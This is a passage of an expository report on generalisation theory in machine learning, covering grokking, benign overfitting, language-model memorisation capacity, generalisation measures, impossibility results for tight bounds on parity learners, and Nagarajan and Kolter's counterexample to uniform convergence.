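The experiment also tests explanations of generalisation. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the version of the paper reissued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, states explicitly that a quantity that is the same in both runs cannot explain why one network generalises and the other doesn't. This rules out the number of weights, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much one training example can change the result, because its definition ignores how the labels relate to the images.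 Later attempts to prove that such networks generalise have had to use something that differs between the runs.

### Fitting noise without harm

Large data sets usually contain some wrong labels, and a network with zero training error has fitted those too. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this does no damage in a much simpler setting, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

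Suppose we want to predict a number from one useful measurement, and we have 1,000 training examples whose recorded answers contain random errors. Each example also has 100,000 faint measurements unrelated to the answer. With so many coefficients, infinitely many formulas match every recorded answer exactly, errors included. We choose the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this formula if it starts from zero.

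The faint measurements work like a fingerprint of each example, and the formula stores each example's random error under its fingerprint. A new example has a fingerprint of its own, which overlaps with any old one by only about one part in 300. A thousand of these overlaps, some positive and some negative, add up to about a tenth of a typical random error. The mean squared error on new examples is then about 1% above the lowest possible. With only 2,000 faint measurements the overlaps are much larger, and the mean squared error doubles. (The measurements must also be faint enough, or the formula will use them in place of the useful one.)

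Bartlett and colleagues proved more generally that overfitting is harmless only if the directions that don't matter for prediction far outnumber the examples. So in this setting harmless overfitting requires overparameterisation, meaning that very different rules fit the sample perfectly. But the training error is zero with 2,000 faint measurements and with 100,000, so it doesn't show whether the fit is harmless. That depends on the distribution of the inputs, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that the answer can be very different for bell-shaped distributions and for others.

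The theory is much less complete for neural networks. A common explanation for why they generalise is that training tends to find simple rules among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about small *classes* of rules, and that no theorem connects a single rule's simplicity to its population error. I find an observation by Zhang and colleagues persuasive here.

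On a set of handwritten digits, the smallest-coefficient formula had a norm (a measure of the overall size of its coefficients) of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 and lowered the error to 0.6%, so the formula that was less simple by this measure made half as many mistakes.

### A network that generalises late

The two Inception runs had different labels. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found high and low error at different points in a single run, with the same network and data throughout.

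The task was division modulo 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible questions, since the divisor can't be zero, and the network trained on a random half of them. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from the equations alone how the numbers relate.

Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the questions, which were not used in training, barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The experimenters called this *grokking*. Training accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement, because it stayed near 100% while the error on the unseen questions fell from about 99% to almost nothing.

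Longer training doesn't always lead to generalisation. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but did not generalise within the 100,000-step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. The time a network takes to generalise also depends heavily on the amount of data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked. According to that formula, doubling the share of the table used for training cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the size of the model cuts it by only 17%.

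### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from the weights how such a network adds. They studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. At frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of k·a/113 of a full turn. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and a full turn returns to the same point, so the sum is taken modulo 113. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

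With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance dropped to chance, and when they deleted everything else instead, it improved slightly.

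Once they knew the mechanism, they looked for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on the training questions depended increasingly on those frequencies, while training loss and test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, up to about epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement on the test thus came at the end of a gradual change in the weights.

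During those 8,000 epochs, the network's score on the held-out questions correctly showed that it was still bad at addition, but not that it was about to become good. The weights did contain that information, but measuring it relied on knowing the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

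It is less clear how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or another form of regularisation. In a sweep reported by *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of ten networks grokked at a weight decay of 0.01, all ten did at settings from 0.1 to 1, and none did at 5. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for its own model that the delay can occur without it. Weight decay seems to be one of several things that can cause grokking.

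Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between learning a rule and memorising the data. They timed how long transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random labels. Small networks learned division faster than they memorised, and they generalised without delay even when they had the capacity to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and the delay in generalising appeared at roughly the size at which the two times were equal, though with a consistent offset. From their fitted curves, they predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tested had a delay in all ten runs.

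### Memorising and generalising in one network

A model can also memorise wrong answers and still generalise. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end of training it had learned almost all of them and still answered new sums correctly.

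The model apparently memorised wrong answers by building on the reasoning it already had. On the wrongly labelled sums, the researchers could still read the correct digit from the third of the model's four layers about 50% of the time, and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. At the fourth layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers to memorise. Removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state made it worse at recalling those wrong answers, although pure recall would not need that information.

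In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. The networks' accuracy on new questions fell sharply. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, accuracy on new questions became nearly perfect, even with 80% of the labels wrong. The weights contained the correct rule, but the memorised errors were interfering with it.

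This trick depends on knowing that the solution consists of waves. A more general method sorted units into memorising and generalising ones without that knowledge, but it helped less because both functions are spread over the same units. Experiments also differ in which labels the networks fit faster. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones, the opposite of what Du and colleagues saw. Liu and Lu suggest that training on the whole data set at every step is part of the reason.

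### How much a language model can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in bits. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn beyond the strings themselves. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode a string in 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604.

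The total rose with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings. The figure varies between models. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per weight in their transformers, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 for small add-on modules trained on top of an existing language model. By any of these figures, the networks in the CIFAR10 experiment had more than enough capacity to store the random labels. Fifty thousand labels with ten options each come to 166,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits per weight of small Inception.

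To measure how much real text a model had memorised, Morris and colleagues subtracted what a reference model could already predict from general knowledge of the language. Models trained on little text memorised it. Once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text began to improve, possibly because it could no longer store passages separately and had to use what they had in common. With the largest training sets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

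This limits how far the random-label result applies to language models. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of that text, and text doesn't compress nearly that well. Such a model could not fit random text of that length, so a low average loss on its training data is evidence that it has learned general patterns.

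However, the average is a poor guide to any particular passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and repeated passages are more likely to be memorised. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights. A model that has learned general patterns from most of its training text may therefore still answer a well-known exam question from memory. Checking for this requires a newly written question of the same kind.

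## A learner of parity functions that cannot know whether it succeeded

Training error could not distinguish the two Inception networks, but someone inspecting a network may also have the training examples, the trained weights and the training code. Parity functions provide a simple example in which even all of this information does not determine the population error.

A *parity function* depends on a fixed set of positions in a string of bits. Its output is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. Strings of ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parity functions, one for each set of positions. Suppose that one of them is the true rule, that all 1,024 strings are equally likely as inputs, and that every label is correct. (Wrong labels would make the true rule much harder to find.)

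### Two rules that fit nine examples

Suppose the sample has nine training examples whose inputs each contain a single 1, in position 2 for the first example, position 3 for the second, and so on up to position 10. Each label shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the true set, because all the other bits are 0. But every input has a 0 in position 1, so no label depends on whether position 1 belongs to the set. Exactly two parity functions therefore fit the sample, one that includes position 1 and one that doesn't.

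These two functions disagree whenever the first bit is 1, which is half of all strings. A learner that returns one of them therefore has a population error of either 0 or 50%. The sample, the learner's code and the rule it returns are the same in both cases.

The same thing happens with any nine *linearly independent* inputs, meaning that none is all zeros or the sum of some of the others, where we add position by position and 1 + 1 = 0. Each independent example halves the number of parity functions that fit, so nine cut the 1,024 down to two. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong choice has an error of 50%. Nine random strings are independent about 58% of the time.

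The two remaining rules disagree on a fresh random example with probability 1/2. If the learner has chosen the wrong one, that rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten of ten fresh examples correctly. Without fresh examples, the learner can only try to judge its choice from some quantity computed from the sample, the rule or the algorithm.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

A *generalisation measure* is a number, computed without held-out data, that is supposed to be higher when the generalisation gap is larger. Researchers have proposed dozens for neural networks, some from proved bounds and others from observation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 of them on more than 10,000 networks trained on images.

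In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained each network on CIFAR10 until the training loss reached the same low value. Nearly all had a training accuracy above 99%, but their generalisation gaps varied widely. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap. They summarised the result as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair correctly and −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly.

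| Measure | What it depends on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | depth and width | −0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | size of the weights and average effect of random changes to them | 0.29 |
| Path norm | products of weights along every route through the network | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | how little the weights must change to raise training error | 0.48 |
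| The true gap with a little noise added | (for comparison) | 0.71 |

The spectral bound ordered about 77% of pairs wrongly. The path norm scored 0.37, but a measure that captured only a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also scored each measure on groups of networks that differed in a single setting, where a depth-only measure scored 0.11 and the path norm 0.31. They noted that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the tasks of the time.

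Averages like these can hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, judged 24 measures by their worst result over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. None was better than a coin flip by that standard, and each measure had at least one change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested how measures react to changes that hardly affect a network's performance. When they switched from one standard optimiser to another, the path norm of an image network went from a starting value near 100,000 to values near 0.1, while its test error barely changed. In some networks they could also make the weights larger without changing any predictions, which increases measures based on weight size. These measures therefore partly reflect how the network was trained rather than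 the rule it learned.

### Estimability

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right measure yet. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether a right measure could exist at all. They call a hypothesis class *estimable* if a single formula E, applied to the learned rule and the sample, gives nearly the right population error:

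|E(A(S), S) − population error of A(S)| < ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples S of n examples

A(S) is the rule that algorithm A returns for the sample S. The same formula has to work for every algorithm that chooses a rule from the class, and for every distribution whose examples some rule in the class labels without error. The numbers ε and δ set the required accuracy and reliability.

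Estimability matters for generalisation bounds because an estimate of the true error can be turned into a bound. If the estimate E is always within ε of the true error, then E + ε is an upper bound that is never more than 2ε too high. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound *uniformly tight* if it stays close to the true error for all algorithms and distributions. If some rule in the class is perfect, such a bound exists exactly when the class is estimable.

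When a class has a large VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no formula can be accurate to better than about 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

A short argument makes the result plausible. If a valid and uniformly tight bound existed, a learner could compute it for every rule that fits the sample and return the rule with the lowest value. The true rule has no errors, so its value would be close to zero, and the returned rule's value would be at least as low. Since the bound is valid, the returned rule would have a low error whatever the true rule was. But a learner with d/2 examples can't succeed for every true rule, because it has no information about the labels of inputs it hasn't seen.

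The figure of 1/8 comes from comparing two learners. There are d equally likely inputs, which the class can label in every possible way, and coin flips decide their true labels. A sample of d/2 examples contains at most half of these inputs. One learner returns a fixed rule whenever that rule fits the sample, and by luck this is the true rule, so its error is 0. The other learner picks at random from all the labellings that fit the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, and so on at least a quarter of all inputs.

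Given the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true rule. Any pair of sample and rule is therefore as likely to come from the lucky learner as from the random one. The formula uses only this pair, so it returns the same number in both cases, and that number is at least 1/8 away from at least one of 0 and 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues show that every formula is off by about this much, in roughly half of all cases, for at least one of the two kinds of learner.

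The theorem applies even when the inputs are ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a collection of photographs from which we draw a sample half its size, assuming nothing about how the photographs relate to their labels.

The lucky learner is artificial, though, and anyone who knew how it worked could easily estimate its error, because its default rule was fixed in advance, like the filter the office bought. An estimator that takes the algorithm into account might therefore do better.

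### When the algorithm is known

Gastpar and colleagues next allow the formula to depend on a complete description of the algorithm. This is enough to estimate the error of some algorithms. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same rule, that rule's training error is a good estimate of its population error. But they prove that for certain sets of targets, no algorithm can both learn the set well from a small sample and have an error that can be estimated over all targets.

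The ten-bit example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the nine training inputs are random. A learner that picks at random among the parity functions that fit finds the true one 39% of the time, whichever function that is. Another learner leaves out position 1 whenever a function without it fits. It succeeds 61% of the time if the true rule leaves out position 1, but only 17% of the time if the true rule includes it. Averaged over all 1,024 targets, its success rate is still 39%, in line with the no-free-lunch count, so its inductive bias raises success on some targets only by lowering it on others.

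An inspector who knows this preference can predict the learner's choice from its code, but this doesn't help the inspector decide whether the choice is right. In 29% of samples, exactly two functions fit, one with position 1 and one without it. The learner returns the one without it, whose error is 0 or 50% with equal probability. Any single estimate of that error is off by at least 25 points in one of the two cases, so the inspector's estimate is off by at least that much in at least 14% of all samples.

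The learner could instead toss a coin to choose between the two functions. Gastpar and colleagues define a randomised algorithm's error as the average over its own random choices, so the coin-tossing learner's error on these samples is exactly 25%. This error is easy to estimate because it is the same for both targets. A learner that does better on one target does worse on the other, and the sample doesn't reveal which target is the true one.

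The general proof uses the same steps. We split the targets into those the algorithm learns well, with an error below ε, and the rest. If the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every target, an algorithm that does well on the first group often has an error above some α on the second. Suppose also that the two groups often produce the same samples. When two targets, one from each group, produce the same sample, the error estimate is the same for both, but the true error is below ε for one and above α for the other. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least (α − ε)/2 for one of them. In the parity example α is 50% and ε is 0, which gives the 25 points.

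The theorem depends on this overlap between samples. If the favoured targets produced samples that looked different from those of other targets, an inspector could tell from the sample whether the target was a favoured one.

Gastpar and colleagues work out figures for learners whose preference has a similar linear structure to the one for leaving out position 1:

- For parity functions with fewer examples than bits, any estimate misses by at least 25 points with a probability of at least 14%. For learners that make no random choices, and at least six examples, the figure is 32%. (With nine examples and ten bits it is about 39%.)
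- With 11 labels, any estimate comes within about 45 points of the true error at most 60% of the time. Tossing a coin achieves this 50% of the time.

The version with 11 labels uses strings of digits from 0 to 10. A rule multiplies each digit by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 11. Two different rules agree on only one input in 11, so a wrong choice has an error of 91%. When a random sample is one example short of determining the rule, its examples are linearly independent about 99% of the time, which leaves exactly 11 rules that fit. Gastpar and colleagues chose 11 because it is close to the ten labels of common image collections.

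Even a simple neural network can represent parity functions, and researchers have proved that certain specially designed networks can learn a suitable set of them by standard training. But classifying photographs of dogs and airplanes is not a parity problem, so Gastpar and colleagues claim only that the result is relevant "at least to some neural networks".

### Assumptions that would make a bound tight

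The theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and data set. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge several objections to a broader reading. The cases people care about may not be overparameterised in their sense, which is that no algorithm could learn all the targets from a sample of this size. Some published bounds may depend on the algorithm or the distribution in ways the theorems don't cover. And uniform tightness may not matter, because anyone with a trained network can check whether a bound is tight. This last objection is fair, but anyone who can run that check already has a better estimate of the error than the bound provides.

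They see two ways to get a bound that is tight wherever it is meant to apply. The first is to state which distributions the bound covers. If we know that the true parity function leaves out position 1, for example, the nine examples with a single 1 identify it, and the learner's error is certainly zero. The second is to assume that the algorithm has some property that prevents it from learning any set of targets to which the theorem applies. The coin-tossing learner satisfies such an assumption, but only by succeeding less often on the favoured targets.

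Many published bounds include no such assumption. For example, some bounds for linear classifiers are low only if the *margin*, the distance from the boundary between the two labels to the nearest training example, is large. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the learner favours the boundary that happens to be the true one. Its error is zero, but some examples lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is high.

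Bounds that give useful numbers may rely on unstated assumptions. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised networks on some real data, including handwritten digits. They used the *PAC-Bayes* method, which bounds the average error of a network with randomly varied weights and compares the distribution of those weights with one fixed before training. Gastpar and colleagues read the result as depending on something like the assumption that training usually ends not far from where it started, in a flat region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. That may well hold for digits, but it isn't obviously true of other data.

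A tight bound can also fail to explain anything. Zhang and Louis examined some of the tightest bounds available, which work by compressing the network. Most of the value of these bounds came from the compressed network's training error, which was large, while the complexity term barely changed with the number of examples. They had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It tracked the differences in difficulty between digits, clothing and CIFAR10 photographs, which a leading PAC-Bayes measure did not capture. But it does not depend on how the network was trained, and in practice it relies on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. Its success is consistent with the first way out, since it depends on how well random networks suit these kinds of images.

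### Stable algorithms

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that return a rule from a favoured set whenever one fits the sample. For any class with a large VC dimension d and a sample of at most √d/10 examples, there is a favoured set for which every estimate of the algorithm's error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. A similar result, with probability 0.16, holds for favoured sets of a suitable size in which any two rules disagree on about half of all inputs. Parity functions have this property, but the newer result does not depend on their algebraic structure.

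In the other direction, they prove that a tight bound exists if the algorithm is sufficiently *loss-stable*, meaning that its error hardly changes when we remove some training examples. The parity learner is very unstable. If we delete one of ten independent examples, two rules fit the remaining examples instead of one, and the learner's error can jump from 0 to 50%.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of tight bounds to how much the algorithm's error still varies once the sample is known. For the learner that leaves out position 1, the error on an ambiguous sample can be 0 or 50%, while the coin-tossing learner's average error is always 25%. An error that varies little is easier to estimate but can still be high, as it is for an algorithm that always returns the same useless rule. Gastpar and colleagues point out that even if some accurate learner exists for a set of distributions,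 there may be no tight bound that can verify success for every other learner. They leave open what happens for samples larger than √d but much smaller than d.

Stability is hard to establish for real training procedures, and proofs usually rely on restrictive assumptions. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tries to verify it by computation instead. It uses formal verification to enclose all the weights that training could reach if the data changed, then converts the result into a bound on the expected generalisation gap. The bound holds without assumptions about the algorithm, but it can be non-vacuous only if the enclosed set of weights is bounded, which the method also checks. Such a certificate is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because in the overparameterised setting an algorithm stable enough to have a tight bound for every distribution cannot also learn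 the sets of targets that the theorem describes.

### Ten fresh examples

These theorems do not cover estimates made with a held-out set, because their estimators use only the training sample and the rule or algorithm. Held-out labels add new information. In the example with ten-bit strings, each fresh example has a 50% chance of distinguishing the two rules that the sample could not.

Setting aside part of the original sample for testing does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose the learner trains on seven of its nine independent examples and keeps two for testing. Eight parity functions fit the seven, so the learner's choice is right with a probability of only 1/8, instead of 1/2 with all nine. If the choice fails either test, the inspector knows that its error is 50%. If it passes both, it is one of the two functions that fit all nine examples, and the inspector still cannot tell whether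 it is the right one. Overall, the inspector can judge the choice correctly 7/8 of the time, but always answering "50%" would do just as well, because the learner is now wrong that often.

Gastpar and colleagues also distinguish measuring an error from explaining it. A held-out set shows how well one trained network does but gives little insight into why, whereas a good bound would predict how other algorithms and networks behave. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point, calling a held-out score "essentially silent" as a theory of generalisation. This is a good reason to keep looking for bounds, but a held-out score is still just as reliable for measuring the error of one fixed rule.

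The measurement also takes few examples. Learning a parity function takes about as many examples as there are bits in the string, or about a million for strings of a million bits. With half that many, at least 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ parity functions still fit, and a learner that returns one of them is almost certainly wrong. Yet a test on ten fresh examples will detect a wrong choice with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, the same as for strings of ten bits.

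## A linear classifier whose low error the standard proof cannot show

The parity learner could have an error of 50% without anything in its training data revealing it. Conversely, a classifier can have a very low error that the usual method of proof cannot establish. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built an example simple enough to work out by hand.

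### One step per example

Each input is a list of numbers in two parts. The first part is short and equals 2u if the label is +1 and −2u if the label is −1, where u is a fixed vector. The second part is noise, made up of D random numbers unrelated to the label, each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. We take 1,000 training examples and set D to 1,000,000. The construction then requires u to have length 1/√1,000. The noise in an input has a squared length of about 32, so it is about 90 times as long as the first part.

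The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. All weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step per example, which here just means adding the input to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracting it if the label is −1. Writing yᵢ for the label of example i and zᵢ for its noise, the learned weights are

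w₁ = 2u + 2u + … + 2u = 2,000u

w₂ = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y₁₀₀₀z₁₀₀₀

Multiplying by the label cancels the sign of each informative part, so these parts all add up in one direction. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so w₂ is only noise.

For a fresh example with label +1, the informative part contributes 2,000u · 2u = 4,000/1,000 = 4 to the score. The noise contributes a sum of a thousand products of unrelated noise vectors, which mostly cancel, leaving a random amount with a standard deviation of 32·√(1,000/D), or about 1. The classifier is wrong only if this amount falls below −4, which happens about once in 26,000 examples, so the population error is 0.004%.

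The classifier does even better on the training examples. For each one, w₂ contains the example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself adds another 32 to the score. This brings the score to about 36, so the training error is zero.

### The same examples with the noise reversed

Suppose we copy the training set and flip the sign of every noise coordinate, but leave the informative parts and the labels unchanged. For an example with label +1, the score was 4 + 32, give or take 1. In the copy it is 4 − 32, or about −28. The classifier gets all 1,000 copied examples wrong.

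A noise coordinate is as likely to be −0.003 as 0.003, so the copy has exactly the same distribution as the original, and someone given only the two data sets could not tell which was the original. The copy is unusual only in relation to this one classifier, and a thousand fresh examples have practically no chance of resembling it.

Uniform convergence has no way to set the copy aside. A two-sided uniform convergence bound is a number b such that, on all but an unlucky share δ of samples, population error and error on the sample differ by at most b for every rule in the class. After the random-label experiments, researchers hoped to get useful bounds by shrinking the class to the rules that training really finds. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as it will go:

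1. Choose any collection T of typical samples with a total probability of at least 1 − δ. The class contains only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from samples in T.
2. Draw a training sample S and let S′ be its copy with the noise reversed. S falls outside T with a probability of at most δ. So does S′, because it has the same distribution.
3. The classifier learned from S has a population error above ε with a probability of at most δ, and it gets some example in S′ right with a probability below δ.
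4. These four probabilities add up to less than 4δ. If δ is at most 1/4, there must be a sample S for which none of the four things happens.
5. For that S, the classifier is in the class and S′ is in T, so b has to cover the pair. The population error is at most ε and the error on S′ is 1. Hence b ≥ 1 − ε.

In our example, b is at least 99.996% for classifiers whose true error is 0.004%. Declaring S′ one of the unlucky samples doesn't help, because the same unlucky samples must be excluded for the whole class, and every classifier has its own bad copy. With δ at 5%, at least 80% of samples meet all the conditions in the proof, so a bound that gives each classifier its own number also fails for most samples.

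### Published bounds that grew with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in trained networks. They spread points evenly over two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As the number of examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. They built the bad data set by moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. This set has the same distribution as the training set, yet the network misclassified every point in it, even when trained on some 60,000 points.

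Pictures of the decision boundary showed why. Between two fresh points, the boundary mostly ran through the gap between the spheres, but near a training point it bent far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the same side. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions around the training data, just as the linear classifier combines w₁ and w₂. The experiment with the spheres doesn't establish this for every setting. When the outer radius was 2, the network also classified the bad set perfectly, so the argument no longer applied.

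A second experiment tested published bounds on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks trained on one image at a time until the correct digit's score was at least 10 higher than the next-highest score on 99% of the training images. Doubling the sample lowered the test error by about a quarter but raised two well-known bounds by about 60%.

Both bounds divide by the square root of the sample size n, but they also multiply by quantities that grew faster than √n, such as the distance the weights moved from their starting values. The linear classifier has a milder form of this problem. Its standard Rademacher bound is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by √n. Each example adds its noise to w₂, so that length also grows like √n, and the bound does not shrink with more data.

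Whether the bounds grew on MNIST depended on the training method. With batches of 32 images, they fell by about 15% each time the training set doubled, still more slowly than the test error did.

### Weaker forms of uniform convergence

On the bad copy, the classifier has a high error even though its population error is low. This is harmless, because a user only needs to know that population error isn't much *higher* than training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that the argument therefore doesn't rule out one-sided bounds. A one-sided bound exists whenever the algorithm generalises, because we can count as typical only the samples from which it learns a good rule. But this assumes the result that the bound was supposed to prove, and Zhou and colleagues agree that existing proofs control both directions at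 once.

They offer a more useful repair, which is to compare a rule only with samples it fits perfectly. The classifier learned from S does not fit S′, so the pair that caused the problem is excluded. The idea is not new, since the bound for finite classes at the start of this report also covered only rules with zero training error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on regression with one group of useful measurements and a vast number of faint junk ones, much like the example of harmless overfitting above. Two-sided uniform convergence fails there too. A formula learned from the copy with reversed junk predicts roughly the negative of each random error in the original sample. It therefore misses by about twice that error, and its squared error on the original sample is about four times the noise level. The two-sided bound can't be lower than about three times the noise level, while the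 real gap is about equal to the noise level.

The zero-error version gives the right answer. Among formulas that fit the sample exactly and whose coefficients have a norm at most α times the smallest that allows such a fit, the worst has a squared error α² times the lowest achievable, in the limit of much junk and many examples. So an exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum has a squared error at most 21% above the lowest achievable. Neither a small norm nor an exact fit is enough alone. But the proof relies on special features of linear regression, and training a deep network does not guarantee an exact minimum norm.

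### Bounds for a simpler stand-in

Deleting w₂ from the linear classifier leaves a rule that has only a few weights and makes no errors, and a classical bound works well for it. But the bound applies to this reduced classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that in their example no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original.

Unlabelled data can close that gap. If the original is wrong on some input, then either the stand-in is wrong there too or the two disagree, and therefore

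error of the original ≤ error of the stand-in + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. In the linear example the two classifiers disagree on one input in 26,000, so a few thousand unlabelled inputs would be enough to show that the original classifier's error is well under 1%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, develop this method for networks, using several kinds of stand-in. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, also eventually used unlabelled data to estimate the error by experiment, without any measure of complexity.

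### PAC-Bayes and compression

The PAC-Bayes method supplies many of the stand-ins. Let P be the distribution over weights fixed before training, called the prior, and let Q be the one that training produces, usually the trained weights with some random noise added. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over samples of n examples, for every Q at once,

average population error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

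KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound exceeds the training error by about 1 percentage point when the divergence is zero, 7 points when it is 500 and 22 points when it is 5,000. Adding more noise to the weights usually lowers the divergence but raises the training error, so the method works well only for networks that tolerate noise.

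If P is spread evenly over a finite class and Q is a single rule, the divergence is ln |H|, the same term as in the finite-class bound. Compression bounds use an uneven prior, as in Solomonoff induction, where a rule with a C-bit description has a probability of around 2⁻ᶜ. The divergence is then about C·ln 2. A network with millions of weights can have a good bound if somebody finds a short description of it, or of a network that behaves similarly.

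These bounds apply to the noisy or compressed network. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noise and compression work by removing the equivalent of w₂. They found that the two main ways of converting a PAC-Bayes bound into one for the original network both bring back the two-sided problem. In the linear example, one of the conversions can never yield a bound below about 22%, which is better than chance but too far above the error of 0.004% to be of much use.

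### Stability

*Algorithmic stability* is how much the learned rule's error changes when we replace one training example, and its definition doesn't require a class of rules. In the linear case, replacing one of the thousand examples shifts the score on a fresh input by about 0.05, compared with a typical score of 4. The classifier is therefore very stable on average, and by the identity at the start of this report, the average change in error equals the generalisation gap.

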